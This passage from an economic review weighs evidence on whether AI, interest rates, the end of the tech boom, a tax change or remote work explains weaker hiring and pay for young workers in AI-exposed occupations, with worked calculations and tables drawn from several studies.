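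Slower hiring can also raise the number of claims without any extra layoffs, because fewer people who lose a job find another before they apply for benefits. If 100 graduates lose their jobs and half find work quickly, 50 may claim. If only 30 find work quickly, 70 may claim, an increase of 40%. Hyman and colleagues conclude that layoffs as well as slower hiring have reduced employment in exposed jobs. Their figures are suggestive, but slower hiring could explain at least part of the increase in claims.

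To check whether unemployment claims can reveal layoffs linked to AI, researchers examined six large employers that had publicly attributed mass layoffs to AI between March 2024 and April 2025. Staff at these employers had been filing about 100 claims a week, and the number rose sharply in the week of the layoffs. About 58% of the people affected filed a claim within ten weeks. If there had been many more layoffs of this kind, they should therefore have shown up in the state total.

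The California and ADP results largely describe different people. Young workers seldom claim unemployment benefits, often because they haven't worked long enough to qualify, and the California tracker's charts leave out everyone aged 16 to 25. Among the age groups shown, claims from highly exposed occupations rose by similar proportions. Experienced graduates in technology may therefore have faced more layoffs while employers hired fewer beginners.

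### Has pay fallen in exposed jobs?

When an employer needs less of some kind of work, it can hire fewer people at the same pay or offer lower pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base pay, adjusted for inflation, grew at about the same rate in more and less exposed jobs at every age.

Hiring fewer beginners can raise average pay by itself, so they also looked separately at people who stayed with the same firm and at new hires. Among those who stayed, pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, but this was not specific to young people. Young people's starting pay had no clear relationship with exposure, while older people's rose slightly faster in exposed jobs. All these differences are small compared with the gap in employment.

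Base pay leaves out bonuses, overtime, commission and company shares, which are often a large part of pay in exposed occupations. If an analyst earns a salary of $80,000 and a bonus of $20,000, halving the bonus cuts total pay by 10% but doesn't change base pay.

Azar and colleagues reach a different conclusion. They studied industries that mostly do office work, such as finance, information and professional services, and found that pay in exposed occupations had fallen behind. They convert each regression estimate into a percentage gap:

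gap = 100 × (*e*^(*bd*) − 1)

Here *b* is the estimated effect of exposure on the logarithm of pay, and *d* is the difference in exposure between the 10th and 90th percentiles, about 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. For junior positions in 2026, *b* is −0.181:

100 × (*e*^(−0.181 × 0.43) − 1) = −7.5%

| Measure of pay | Year | Gap between 10th and 90th percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated starting pay, all positions | 2026 | −10.8% |
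| Estimated starting pay, junior positions | 2026 | −7.5% |
| Estimated starting pay, mid-level positions | 2026 | −3.2% |
| Estimated starting pay, senior positions | 2026 | −1.8% (not significant) |
| Pay stated in job advertisements | 2026 | −8.7% |
| Median hourly wage in an official survey | 2025 | −4.9% |

These are relative declines, so pay in the more exposed occupations may still have risen. Pay in junior positions fell behind at every age, and most among people over 40, so the relative decline seems to depend more on rank than on youth.

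The pay gap for all positions is larger than the gap at any single rank. A shift towards junior positions in exposed occupations could explain this, because it would lower average pay even if pay at each rank stayed the same. The calculations also use slightly different samples, which may account for some of the difference.

An earlier version of the paper, *AI Is Already Eroding Wages* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2025), doesn't support such a shift. It compared whole firms, using the mix of occupations each employed just before ChatGPT's release. Junior positions made up a smaller share of new positions at exposed firms, and mid-level positions a larger one. Relative to the least exposed fifth of firms, starting pay at the others fell by 4.5% on average, by 6.3% for junior positions and by 5.9% for mid-level ones. Senior pay was stable or rose.

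Both versions use Revelio data, so the earlier one is not independent confirmation. In both, pay fell most in junior positions, but the mid-level result depends more on whether the comparison is between firms or between occupations within the same firm.

### Why the results on pay differ

ADP records what employers pay, whereas Revelio estimates most starting salaries. Its model combines salary data from job advertisements, visa applications, a household survey and online self-reports with details such as the employer, job title and location. If the model is wrong about how pay for a given job title has changed, the study's estimates will be wrong too. Advertised pay also fell, which makes it less likely that the model alone produced the result, but employers may end up paying something different from what they advertise.

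The two studies also compare pay differently. Brynjolfsson and colleagues look at pay across all the industries in their sample, without controls. Azar and colleagues compare occupations within the same firm and year, which removes the effect of any firm-wide pay freeze. Their comparison might therefore detect a decline in pay that differences between firms hide in the ADP averages.

Changes in who gets hired could lower starting pay even if employers offered each person as much as before. The earlier version of the paper found that new junior and mid-level hires at exposed firms had less education than before. But in the 2026 version, controlling for sex, race, education and experience reduced the estimated effect by only about 6%. The controls can't capture differences that a résumé doesn't show, such as how well someone performs in an interview.

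The size of the wage decline also depends on how Azar and colleagues weight the data. In the official survey, they estimate an average decline of about 4.6% for 2023–25. Without the weights that make more and less exposed occupations comparable, the estimate is about 1.3%. In the Revelio data, the average decline since ChatGPT's release shrinks from 5.8% to about 2.5% if each combination of firm, occupation and city counts equally. The decline is larger at big firms, which count for less under equal weighting.

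Pay may also take longer to adjust than hiring. Employers rarely cut the salaries of existing staff, and research cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues finds that starting pay is also slow to fall. If a beginner's work is now worth $45,000 to a firm but the firm won't offer less than its usual $50,000, it will hire fewer beginners. Inflation can gradually reduce the real value of that pay, since a salary frozen for three years loses about 9% of its value if prices rise by 3% a year. This could explain why the gap in the Revelio data has kept growing, but not why the ADP data show no clear effect on young people's starting pay, since both studies look at new hires.

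The two sets of employment results are easier to reconcile than the pay results, because the official survey in which Azar and colleagues found no detectable fall in employment covers workers of all ages. Their pay results conflict with both the payroll study and the work of Johnston and Makridis, who found that wages rose with exposure in comparisons between states.

Azar and colleagues think pay has fallen behind because people in exposed jobs have fewer other offers. An employer has less reason to raise pay if its staff are unlikely to leave. Among the most exposed fifth of workers, 1% higher pay went with about 5.2% fewer departures before ChatGPT and only 2.9% fewer afterwards. A standard formula turns these elasticities into the percentage by which the value of a worker's extra output exceeds their pay:

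before: 1 / (2 × 5.158) = 9.7%

after: 1 / (2 × 2.947) = 17.0%

Azar and colleagues treat this as an illustration, because the formula ignores bargaining and other influences on pay. The underlying change could come from weaker demand for AI-exposed work or from workers' difficulty moving into other occupations.

### Does AI remove the simple part of a job or the expert part?

Average pay could also stay flat because AI raises it in some jobs and lowers it in others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite David Autor and Neil Thompson's argument that the effect on pay depends on which of a job's tasks the technology removes. Removing the simple tasks may reduce employment but raise pay, while removing the tasks that require more expertise may lower pay.

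An accounts clerk might spend half the week typing in invoices and half tracing errors. If software types in the invoices, the firm needs fewer clerks, but pay may rise because fewer people have the skills for the remaining work. If software traces the errors instead, almost anyone can do the remaining work, and pay may fall even if the firm employs as many clerks as before. The clerk's exposure score could be the same in both cases, so a study that sorts jobs by exposure could average a 4% pay rise in one job with a 4% fall in another and find no effect.

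AI may have removed simpler tasks from young software developers' work. Their employment fell after ChatGPT's release, while their base pay grew somewhat faster than that of older developers. But the difference in pay growth has since narrowed, and it may have arisen only because firms stopped filling their lowest-paid developer jobs. Azar and colleagues found a decline in junior pay, which fits better with AI making junior workers' expertise less scarce, though weaker demand for junior staff would also lower their pay.

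## Did the change begin before ChatGPT, and could interest rates explain it?

Demand for junior staff may also have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. The main evidence is that when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, employers had already been advertising fewer AI-exposed jobs since the spring, and unemployment had begun to rise among people who used to do them. The Federal Reserve had started raising interest rates that March.

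### Unemployment in exposed jobs

Frank and colleagues estimate how likely people in each occupation are to claim unemployment benefits. Every month, US states report how many people claimed in one week and which of 22 occupational groups they last worked in. Frank and colleagues combine these reports with official employment figures:

risk = 4*u* / (4*u* + *n*)

Here *u* is the number of claimants in one state and occupational group, and *n* is the number of people employed in that group in the state. If a state has 1,000 claimants from computing jobs and 96,000 people working in computing, the risk is 4,000 / (96,000 + 4,000) = 4%. The factor of four scales one week up to a month. This counts a person who claims every week of the month four times, which overstates the risk but hardly affects comparisons over time.

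By these estimates, risk is usually 20% to 80% lower in fully exposed work than in unexposed work. The difference grew during the pandemic, began to shrink in early 2022 and had disappeared in some quarters of 2023–25. The table gives average risk, in per cent, for six of the groups, starting with the most exposed.

| Occupational group | 2015–19 | 2020–21 | 2022 | 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
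| Computer and mathematical | 3.8 | 6.4 | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| Office and administrative support | 3.3 | 9.2 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Business and finance | 3.1 | 5.7 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Arts and entertainment | 5.0 | 14.7 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| Food preparation | 2.7 | 15.5 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Construction | 11.8 | 16.9 | 8.4 | 8.8 |

Risk was unusually low in 2022, so much of the later rise was a return to normal. But the only three of the 22 groups with a higher risk in 2023–25 than before the pandemic (2015–19) were computing, arts and legal work, which are all among the six most exposed. Risk was 19% above its pre-pandemic level in computing and 25% below it in construction.

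Frank and colleagues dated the change using a statistical method that searches for sudden shifts in average risk. It found one in April 2022 in all five exposure quintiles, including the least exposed, so the shift was not specific to exposed jobs. The date is also doubtful because the method requires shifts to be at least 12 months apart, and in every quintile it placed them exactly that far apart, in April 2020, April 2021 and April 2022. A lower average from April 2022 could also mark the end of high pandemic claims instead of the start of a new rise.

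The plain monthly and quarterly figures are better evidence. They show that risk in exposed jobs reached its lowest point in early 2022, rose before ChatGPT's release and then levelled off. Frank and colleagues argue that if AI were the cause, risk should have kept rising as more firms adopted it. They acknowledge exceptions in a few states, including California and Washington, where risk in computing rose after the release.

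Many new graduates can't claim unemployment benefits, so Frank and colleagues also studied 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. For each month after graduation, they compared a class's share of new jobs in the most exposed tenth of occupations with its share of all new jobs. A class that got 12% of all new jobs but 9% of those in the most exposed occupations would have a gap of −25%, because 9 is 25% less than 12. The classes of 2021 and 2022 did worse on this measure than earlier classes had at the same stage, and the shortfall began before ChatGPT. They also got fewer of the well-paid jobs, so their difficulties weren't limited to exposed occupations.

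### Vacancies peaked as interest rates began to rise

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) attribute the decline mainly to interest rates. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI products. They analysed 238 million US job advertisements from September 2019 to August 2025, using the same exposure scores as the payroll study. Vacancies in the most exposed fifth peaked in March and April 2022, as the Federal Reserve began its steepest rate rises in four decades, then fell sharply for the rest of the year.

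They also doubt that firms could have replaced young staff with AI so quickly. Almost half of the fall in employment among young software developers and customer service representatives had occurred by June 2023. OpenAI had first let other companies use ChatGPT's model in their software that March, and it launched a version with privacy and security assurances for businesses in August. In the last quarter of 2023, fewer than 10% of large businesses told the Census Bureau that they planned to use AI in producing goods or services within six months.

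Higher interest rates make it more expensive to borrow and expand. Iscenko and Curto Millet think this affects exposed jobs more than others because those jobs are concentrated in sectors that are especially sensitive to the cost of capital. About 38% of workers in the most exposed quintile are in information, finance or professional services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed. Vacancies in exposed occupations also fell more than others in early 2020, when generative AI can't have been the reason.

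A general hiring freeze could then produce the pattern by age, because the youngest group depends most on new hires. Iscenko and Curto Millet imagine an occupation with the same number of workers at every age from 22 to 65, where employers neither hire nor dismiss anyone for a year. The 22–25 group shrinks by 25%, while the older groups stay the same size.

If this explanation is right, vacancies for junior and senior staff should have fallen together. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that they did, and that the fall in junior vacancies levelled off sooner. Liberty Street Economics also found no clear divergence between junior and senior vacancies in exposed occupations. But a study by Simon, cited by Hosseini and Lichtinger, found the opposite.

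The timing is also a problem for the interest rate explanation. According to Liberty Street Economics, vacancies in more exposed occupations began to fall behind others before 2022. There was no clear further break after ChatGPT's release, and the gap stopped widening after 2023. If the gap did open before 2022, it predates the first rate rise, so higher rates may have widened it but can't have started it.

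### Did young workers only lose their pandemic gains?

Exposed jobs held up better than others early in the pandemic, so young workers in them may just have lost an unusual advantage. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this using the ADP firms with records since 2018. The table shows employment of 22–25-year-olds in the most exposed quintile relative to the least exposed, with the 2018–19 level set to zero.

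| Date | Relative position |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 0 |
| Mid-2020 | +13 points |
| November 2022 | about 0 |
| June 2026 | −17 points |

The fall from the peak is about 30 points. The first 13 reversed the pandemic boom, and the other 17 took young workers in exposed jobs below where they were before it. If firms had only been correcting the boom, the fall should have stopped in late 2022, when the extra jobs were gone, but it has continued for more than three years since.

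This argument rules out a simple reversal, and the ADP records count against one that overshoots. A firm that hired too many 23-year-olds in 2021 and kept them would have too many 27-year-olds by 2025, and might hire fewer beginners to compensate. If this explained the change, employment of people in their late twenties should have grown faster in exposed jobs than in other jobs, but it grew more slowly.

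The argument also does not exclude a separate cause that took over as the boom ended. Brynjolfsson and colleagues name remote work and disrupted education as possible causes alongside AI. In their figures, the decline did not speed up when ChatGPT arrived. The relative position fell by 13 points in the 29 months before November 2022, or about 5.4 points a year, and by 17 points in the 43 months after it, or about 4.7 points a year.

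When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare jobs within the same firm in their February 2026 note on interest rates, the decline becomes notable only in 2024. They conclude that other factors explain at least part of the earlier fall. A start in 2024 fits AI as a cause better, because firms had more capable tools by then. But this result predates the revision that more than halved the within-firm gap for the most exposed quintile.

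The continued fall in employment in the payroll records doesn't necessarily conflict with the unemployment claims, which stopped worsening. A firm that stops hiring beginners employs fewer young people without adding to unemployment claims, since most beginners it doesn't hire can't claim benefits.

### Tests of the interest rate explanation

Interest rate rises hit some occupations harder than others, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether the hardest-hit occupations were also the most exposed to AI. They controlled for each occupation's sensitivity to rates in the occupation regression, using estimates from a 2020 study by Gregor Zens and colleagues. The gap for the youngest workers in the most exposed quintile barely changed, from 17.9 to 17.8 points. On average, AI-exposed jobs were less sensitive to rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure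 to AI.

This test is unconvincing because it doesn't measure the right sensitivity to interest rates. The estimates come from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflect effects on goods-producing industries, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge. They could therefore miss the effect on a software company that cut hiring in 2022 because investors stopped funding its growth. In their February note, Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that the estimates use broader occupational groups than the AI scores and don't separate young workers from older ones.

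Tucker, who found fewer young hires in exposed industries, measures their sensitivity to interest rates with a method called a local projection. It works as follows:

1. Find the part of each interest rate change that came as a surprise. If investors expected a rise of 0.5 percentage points and the central bank announced 0.75, the surprise is 0.25. Expected changes are less useful because they usually respond to the state of the economy, which also affects hiring.
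2. Choose a horizon, such as four quarters, and use a regression to estimate how employment four quarters after a surprise depends on its size.
3. Repeat this with a separate regression for every other horizon. The estimates together trace how employment responds over time.
4. Compare the responses of more and less exposed industries.

Tucker found that highly exposed industries are not especially sensitive to unexpected rate changes on average. A second step, called a historical decomposition, adds up the effects of the surprises that actually happened. Suppose a surprise of one percentage point lowers young employment in exposed industries, relative to others, by 1% after four quarters and 3% after eight. If there was a surprise of 0.5 points eight quarters ago and one of 1 point four quarters ago, their combined effect today is:

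0.5 × (−3%) + 1 × (−1%) = −2.5%

If young workers' employment has fallen 10% behind, these interest-rate surprises explain a quarter of the decline. A quarter is also the most that Tucker attributes to monetary policy in the actual data up to mid-2025, counting surprises up to 2023. The surprises don't appear to explain the rapid fall in hiring. But the Federal Reserve raised rates in 2022 largely in response to inflation, and counting only surprises leaves out any effect of the rises that employers and investors expected.

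Frank and colleagues reach a conclusion more favourable to the interest rate explanation. They relate unemployment risk to exposure and to the Federal Reserve's main interest rate. With a rate of zero, their model puts risk 66% lower in a fully exposed occupation than in an unexposed one. With a rate of 5%, the difference is only 19%:

10^(−0.467) = 0.34

10^(−0.467 + 0.075 × 5) = 0.81

Frank and colleagues find that exposed jobs appear to get much worse after ChatGPT if their model doesn't let the effect of interest rates vary with exposure. When it does, the apparent decline disappears. A study could therefore easily mistake the effect of rate rises for that of AI, but it could just as easily make the opposite mistake. Between January 2015 and ChatGPT's release, the interest rate was above 3% in only two months, October and November 2022. With so few months of high rates before ChatGPT,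 the model can hardly separate the two effects. Frank and colleagues say that their results don't identify causes.

The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers*, which covers young workers in general, leaves room for both explanations. It finds that the business cycle matters most, but that growing demand for AI skills explains a meaningful share of the recent deterioration in young workers' outcomes. This demand is measured by counting job advertisements that ask for skills such as machine learning. The St. Louis Fed suggests that employers now expect more of beginners, which is different from replacing them with AI.

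### The technology boom and a tax change

Frank and colleagues note that job advertisements for software developers peaked in early 2022 and then fell sharply. The fall looks like a correction of the technology industry's pandemic hiring boom.

The US tax change made developers more expensive in the same year, because firms had to spread the deduction for research spending, including developers' salaries, over five years. Under the old rule, a start-up that earned $1 million and spent it all on developers had no taxable profit. If it can deduct only a fifth of that spending in the first year, it has a taxable profit of $800,000 and owes $168,000 at a 21% tax rate, although it has no money left. Frank and colleagues treat the effect on hiring as a hypothesis, because they know of no peer-reviewed estimate of it.

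The gap in the ADP records barely changes without computer occupations and shrinks by roughly a seventh without technology firms. Given these results, Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that neither the end of the boom nor the tax change explains most of the gap.

However, they ran these checks separately. The check without computer occupations still included recruiters and accountants at technology firms, and the one without technology firms still included developers at banks, so either result could partly reflect the boom or the tax change. That effect would have to be large to explain most of the remaining gap, since most exposed jobs outside technology firms have nothing to do with software.

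The tax change is harder to rule out for programmers. In *AI and Coder Employment*, Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto (2026) found that growth in programming jobs slowed sharply after ChatGPT's release, and that a slowdown in the industries that employ programmers doesn't account for this. Something therefore affected the occupation itself, which counts against a slump in the technology industry as the explanation. But the tax change affected programmers in every industry, so it could have produced the same result.

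### Earlier AI tools and hiring cuts in anticipation

ChatGPT can't have caused the fall in vacancies in spring 2022, but other AI tools already existed. GitHub Copilot, which became generally available in June 2022 after a year of limited preview, may have affected some programming jobs. Frank and colleagues point out that Copilot can't easily explain why unemployment risk rose just as early in office support, engineering and legal work, and they know of no other AI tool from that time that could have affected so many occupations.

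Employers may also have cut hiring because they expected AI to improve. This could explain a fall that began in early 2023, but could hardly explain one that began a year earlier. An experiment that Frank and colleagues describe also casts some doubt on this explanation. Employers who saw evidence of how much office work AI could automate raised their estimates but didn't change their hiring plans. They expected higher productivity, new roles and more training instead.

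None of this shows what has kept the gap widening since. AI improved gradually and firms adopted it at different times, so its effect could have built up without a visible break in any month. Suppose other causes widened the gap by 5 points in 2022, 3 in 2023 and 1 in 2024, while AI added nothing in 2022, 2 points in 2023 and 4 in 2024. The gap would widen by 5 points every year, just as it would if other causes added 5 points every year and AI added none. An early start shows that AI can't be the only cause, but not whether AI caused 6 of those 15 points or none.

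## Could remote work explain the fall in junior hiring?

Remote work spread in 2020, early enough to have caused a decline that began before ChatGPT. The economist David Deming reports in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* (Forked Lightning newsletter, 2026) that Americans worked from home on 5% of working days in 2019, more than 60% during the pandemic and 25% in May 2026. The jobs people can do from home are also mostly the ones exposed to AI. Lambert and Schindler argue in *The Broken Ladder* (2026) that economists may therefore have mistaken an effect of remote work for one of AI.

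### Why remote work could hurt beginners

Junior staff take up some of their senior colleagues' time. In Lambert and Schindler's model, the value of a junior's work to the firm is:

net output = junior's own output − (share of a senior's time used × senior's output)

Suppose a senior produces $100 an hour, and a junior produces $50 an hour but takes up 10% of a senior's time. The junior's net output is $50 − 0.1 × $100 = $40 an hour. If supervising the junior remotely takes 20% of the senior's time, the junior's net output falls to $30 an hour.

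Firms also hire juniors because some of them become seniors. Suppose a senior is worth $100,000 to the firm beyond their pay, while a junior produces only enough to cover their own pay. Each year 25% of juniors are promoted and 20% leave, and the firm discounts future gains by 5%. A junior is then worth 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.20 + 0.05) × $100,000 = $50,000. If juniors learn more slowly from home and only 20% are promoted each year, a junior's value drops to about $44,000. In the model, either change leads the firm to hire fewer juniors relative to seniors.

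*The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2023, revised June 2026) studies software engineers at a large online retailer. Before the pandemic, engineers whose whole team sat in one building received 23.9% more comments on their code than those whose teams were split between two buildings a ten-minute walk apart. About three-quarters of this advantage disappeared when the offices closed, and young and newly hired engineers lost the most feedback. When a team that had shared a building gained just one new hire at another site, the original teammates gave each other much less feedback, although they still sat together.

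Senior engineers wrote more code once they no longer sat near their teammates, which supports only part of Lambert and Schindler's model. Distance seems to have slowed learning at this retailer because seniors spent less time helping juniors, not because supervising them took more time.

The retailer also hired younger engineers when its offices were open. More than half of its new engineers were under 29 then, compared with less than a third when the offices were closed. While the offices were open, new engineers at headquarters were 7 to 10 years younger than those who joined as remote workers or at other sites. A general slump in junior hiring wouldn't explain that difference, though experienced engineers may be more likely to apply for remote jobs.

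### How remote work could be mistaken for AI

Lambert and Schindler checked whether the same thing happened elsewhere, using Revelio's résumé data on 243 million new hires in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Like Hosseini and Lichtinger, they counted the lowest two of Revelio's seven seniority levels as junior. They also analysed 407 million job advertisements from the data company Lightcast and counted how many asked for three years' experience or less.

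They measured an occupation's exposure to remote work by the share of its job advertisements in 2021–22 that offered remote or hybrid work at least one day a week. They measured exposure to AI with the scores from *GPTs are GPTs*. The two rankings of occupations have a correlation of 0.77. Software developers and accountants rank near the top of both, and electricians and janitors near the bottom.

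Because remote work and AI exposure overlap so much, an analysis that includes only AI exposure can show an AI effect that doesn't exist. In the invented example below, remote work reduces the junior share of new hires by 5 percentage points and AI has no effect.

| Number of occupations | AI exposure | Remote work | Change in junior share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | High | Common | −5 points |
| 1 | High | Rare | 0 |
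| 1 | Low | Common | −5 points |
| 4 | Low | Rare | 0 |

The junior share falls by an average of 4 points in the five occupations with high AI exposure and 1 point in the other five. A study that ignored remote work would conclude that AI had reduced the junior share by 3 points. Economists call this error omitted-variable bias. Comparing only occupations where remote work is equally common removes the bias, but the estimate then depends heavily on the two occupations where exposure to AI and exposure to remote work differ. Among real jobs, lawyers rank higher for remote work than for AI, while receptionists rank higher for AI. Deming notes that junior hiring fell more in jobs that, like lawyers' jobs, rank higher for remote work.

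### What Lambert and Schindler found

Financial analysts are about two standard deviations more exposed to remote work than construction carpenters. By 2025, a difference of that size in exposure to either remote work or generative AI, each considered alone, predicted a fall of 4 to 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. The share of advertisements asking for little experience fell by about 3 points.

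Lambert and Schindler then included both exposures in the same regression. The table gives the percentage-point change from 2017–19 to 2023–25 for a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure.

| Outcome and comparison | Remote work alone | Remote work with AI | AI alone | AI with remote work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior share of hires, by state and occupation | −1.69 | −1.42 | −1.34 | −0.41 |
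| Junior share of hires, by firm and occupation | −1.88 | −1.57 | −1.59 | −0.45 |
| Advertisements asking for little experience, by state and occupation | −1.04 | −1.12 | −0.63 | 0.11 |
| Advertisements asking for little experience, by firm and occupation | −1.29 | −1.17 | −1.03 | −0.15 |

When remote work and AI are included together, the remote-work estimates hardly change, while the AI estimates shrink and are no longer statistically significant. But the AI estimates are imprecise. The estimated effect on the junior share is −0.41 points with a standard error of 0.36, so AI could still have reduced that share by about 1.1 points. The results for job advertisements leave less room for an effect of AI.

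The pattern doesn't depend on a single group of occupations. It also holds in 15 of 16 comparisons by country. The exception is hiring in the United Kingdom, where AI exposure remains significant when Lambert and Schindler compare occupations within each nation. With other measures of AI exposure and remote work exposure, remote work had a larger effect than AI in 21 of 24 regressions.

A regression can also mistakenly attribute AI's effect to remote work if the AI scores are less accurate than the remote-work scores. Lambert and Schindler simulated data in which AI caused the whole decline, then added random errors to the AI scores that varied as much as the true scores. The regression wrongly attributed the decline to remote work in only 4.8% of 500 runs. Random error is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the scores could also be systematically wrong. For example, they don't distinguish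 between using AI to automate work and using it to complement work, and in the payroll records only automation is associated with falling employment among young workers.

Remote-work exposure could also be a proxy for some other feature of office jobs. Lambert and Schindler calculate that an unmeasured trait could erase the remote-work effect if it explained 4% to 8% of the remaining variation in both exposure and hiring, compared with 0.4% to 2% for the effect of AI taken alone. The remote-work result is therefore more robust, but not by a wide margin. Their main regressions don't control for education, the control that most shrinks the AI gap in the payroll records.

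### Firms that offered remote work

Lambert and Schindler also compared firms that advertised any remote or hybrid job in 2021–22 with firms that advertised none, matching them on how exposed their jobs were to AI and remote work. The junior share of new hires fell 1.3 percentage points more at the firms that offered remote work, or 1.0 points more with further controls for both exposures. The share of advertisements asking for little experience also fell more at these firms, by similar amounts.

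This is better evidence than an exposure score, because it measures what firms did. But firms choose whether to offer remote work, and some may have offered it to attract experienced people they already wanted. Lambert and Schindler also had no comparable measure of AI adoption. Gregor Schubert, whom Deming cites, found that firms that took up remote work in the pandemic were more likely to invest in AI afterwards. AI could therefore have caused some of the fall in junior hiring at these firms.

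The timing is also a problem for the remote work explanation. Remote work rose fastest in 2020, but the junior share of hires fell most sharply from late 2022. Lambert and Schindler suggest that firms changed their hiring only when emergency arrangements became permanent in 2022 and 2023, which could explain the delay. Remote work is a weaker explanation for why the gap among young workers in the payroll records kept widening until 2026, since remote work had been fairly stable for years by then.

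### Unemployment among young graduates

Emanuel and colleagues attribute 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since before the pandemic to remote work. They used the Current Population Survey to compare graduates under 29 with older graduates, in jobs that can and can't be done remotely. Between 2017–19 and 2022–24, unemployment in remote-capable jobs rose by 0.88 percentage points among young graduates and fell by 0.11 points among older ones. The gap between young and older graduates grew by 0.65 points more in these jobs than in other jobs.

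About 61% of young graduates work in remote-capable jobs, and unemployment among all young graduates rose by 0.63 points. The calculation is:

0.65 × 0.61 = 0.40 points

0.40 / 0.63 = 64%

The 64% estimate is very uncertain. The p-value of the triple difference is 0.029, which implies a standard error of about 0.3 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 119% for the share that remote work explains. The calculation also assumes that remote work caused the whole triple difference, so anything else that hurt young people in office jobs more than older people in those jobs would be counted as an effect of remote work.

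AI is one possible explanation, but the triple difference hardly changes when Emanuel and colleagues control for AI exposure, and the age gap opened before generative AI spread. In *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (2026), Emanuel and the same co-authors conclude that remote work explains most of the increase, though they expect that AI may matter more in future. Harrington repeats this caution about AI in Michigan Public's *Remote work -- not AI -- has sidelined recent college graduates, research finds* (2026). The total increase is small, from 3.1% in 2017–19 to 3.7% in 2022–25.

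### A different result in the payroll records

Brynjolfsson and colleagues added remote work to their comparison of occupations, using the exposure measure that Lambert and Schindler shared with them. They also tried an older measure, which classifies occupations by whether people could do the work from home. The table shows the employment gap, in percentage points, between 22–25-year-olds in the most and least exposed quintiles.

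| Control | Firms since 2018 | Firms since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Share of advertisements offering remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Whether the work can be done from home | −17.3 | −17.1 |

Remote work accounts for at most about a seventh of the gap in these estimates. Even among jobs that people can't do from home, young workers in exposed occupations such as bank teller, office clerk and receptionist fell behind, and remote work is unlikely to be a direct cause there.

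These regressions measure employment, but Lambert and Schindler measure hiring, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues also replicated Lambert and Schindler's comparison by state and occupation as closely as they could with ADP data. The table gives the change in the junior share of new hires relative to 2019, in percentage points per standard deviation of exposure.

| Exposure | 2018 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
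|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | −0.43 | −0.48 | −0.76 | −0.81 | −1.06 |
| Remote work alone | −0.15 | −0.18 | −0.31 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| AI with remote work | −0.59 | −0.64 | −0.98 | −0.85 | −1.52 |
| Remote work with AI | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.59 |

In this study, AI exposure predicts a falling junior share, and the estimate grows when the regression includes remote work. Remote work predicts little, even when AI exposure is left out. The two studies therefore find different hiring patterns even before they try to separate the effects of AI exposure and remote work, which are correlated.

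The result for AI depends a good deal on the base year. The junior share in exposed occupations was unusually high in 2019. Relative to that year, the joint estimate for 2018 is −0.59 and statistically significant. Measured from 2018, the fall would be only 0.26 points by 2024 and 0.93 points by 2025. Most of it would have come in a single year, between 2024 and 2025, but by then AI was more capable and more firms used it. Lambert and Schindler's before-and-after estimates depend less on 2019 because they average the three years from 2017 to 2019.

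### Why the two studies disagree

Lambert and Schindler define juniors by rank, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues define them by age when they repeat the analysis. If a firm starts filling its junior posts with 30-year-olds instead of 23-year-olds, the share of young people among its new hires falls, but the share hired into junior posts stays the same. If it instead starts hiring 25-year-olds at a higher rank, the share hired into junior posts falls, but the share of young people doesn't.

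Rank is also a broad measure, because the lowest two levels made up about 67% of new hires in the United States in 2019 and include many people who are not beginners. A firm could also reduce its junior share by giving the same jobs more senior titles, without changing whom it hired. Title changes can't explain the similar result for the experience that employers ask for. But more than half of US advertisements don't state an experience requirement, so Lambert and Schindler had to adjust for the missing figures.

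The difference between comparing people by age and by rank can't be the whole explanation, however, because Emanuel and colleagues also compare people by age and find worse outcomes for the young in remote-capable jobs. But they measure unemployment, which doesn't count young people who settle for less exposed jobs.

The sources also cover different workers. The résumés come mainly from LinkedIn, where office workers are far more likely than cleaners or labourers to have a profile, so coverage of the less exposed comparison group is incomplete. The ADP sample includes few small firms, which may have taken up remote work differently. The mix of countries is a less likely reason, because Lambert and Schindler find much the same pattern for the United States alone.

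Remote work should most hurt workers who need the most training, and workers aged 22 to 25 fit that description better than two-thirds of all new hires do. In the payroll records, however, remote work is only weakly linked to their hiring, which seriously weakens the case that it is the main cause of their losses. Lambert and Schindler have stronger evidence that employers in remote-friendly occupations now want more experience. Defining juniors by age in the résumés and by job title in the payroll records would show how much of the disagreement between the two sources comes from how they define juniors.

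### Did remote work prepare jobs for AI?

Deming argues that the two causes worked in sequence. Entry-level office jobs used to combine routine tasks with an apprenticeship. In 2019 the consulting firm Deloitte trained nearly 10,000 graduates this way. Remote work made the apprenticeship harder to provide and made it easier to hire experienced people from elsewhere. More than 12% of new hires now live over 50 miles from their workplace, compared with less than 4% of all workers in 2019.

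Remote work also moved office tasks into shared documents, chat threads and support tickets. Deming compares this to the shipping container, which standardized cargo so that machines could handle it. A request that a manager once made across a desk became a written record that AI could later read and act on. Once AI can do routine tasks cheaply, a junior worker has less to offer in return for training.

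If this is right, remote work and AI together may reduce junior hiring by more than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose remote work alone would reduce a firm's junior hires by 2 in 100, AI alone would also reduce them by 2, and the two together reduce them by 8. The extra 4 can't be attributed to either cause alone. And if remote work led the firm to adopt AI, controlling for remote work shifts part of AI's effect into the estimate for remote work.

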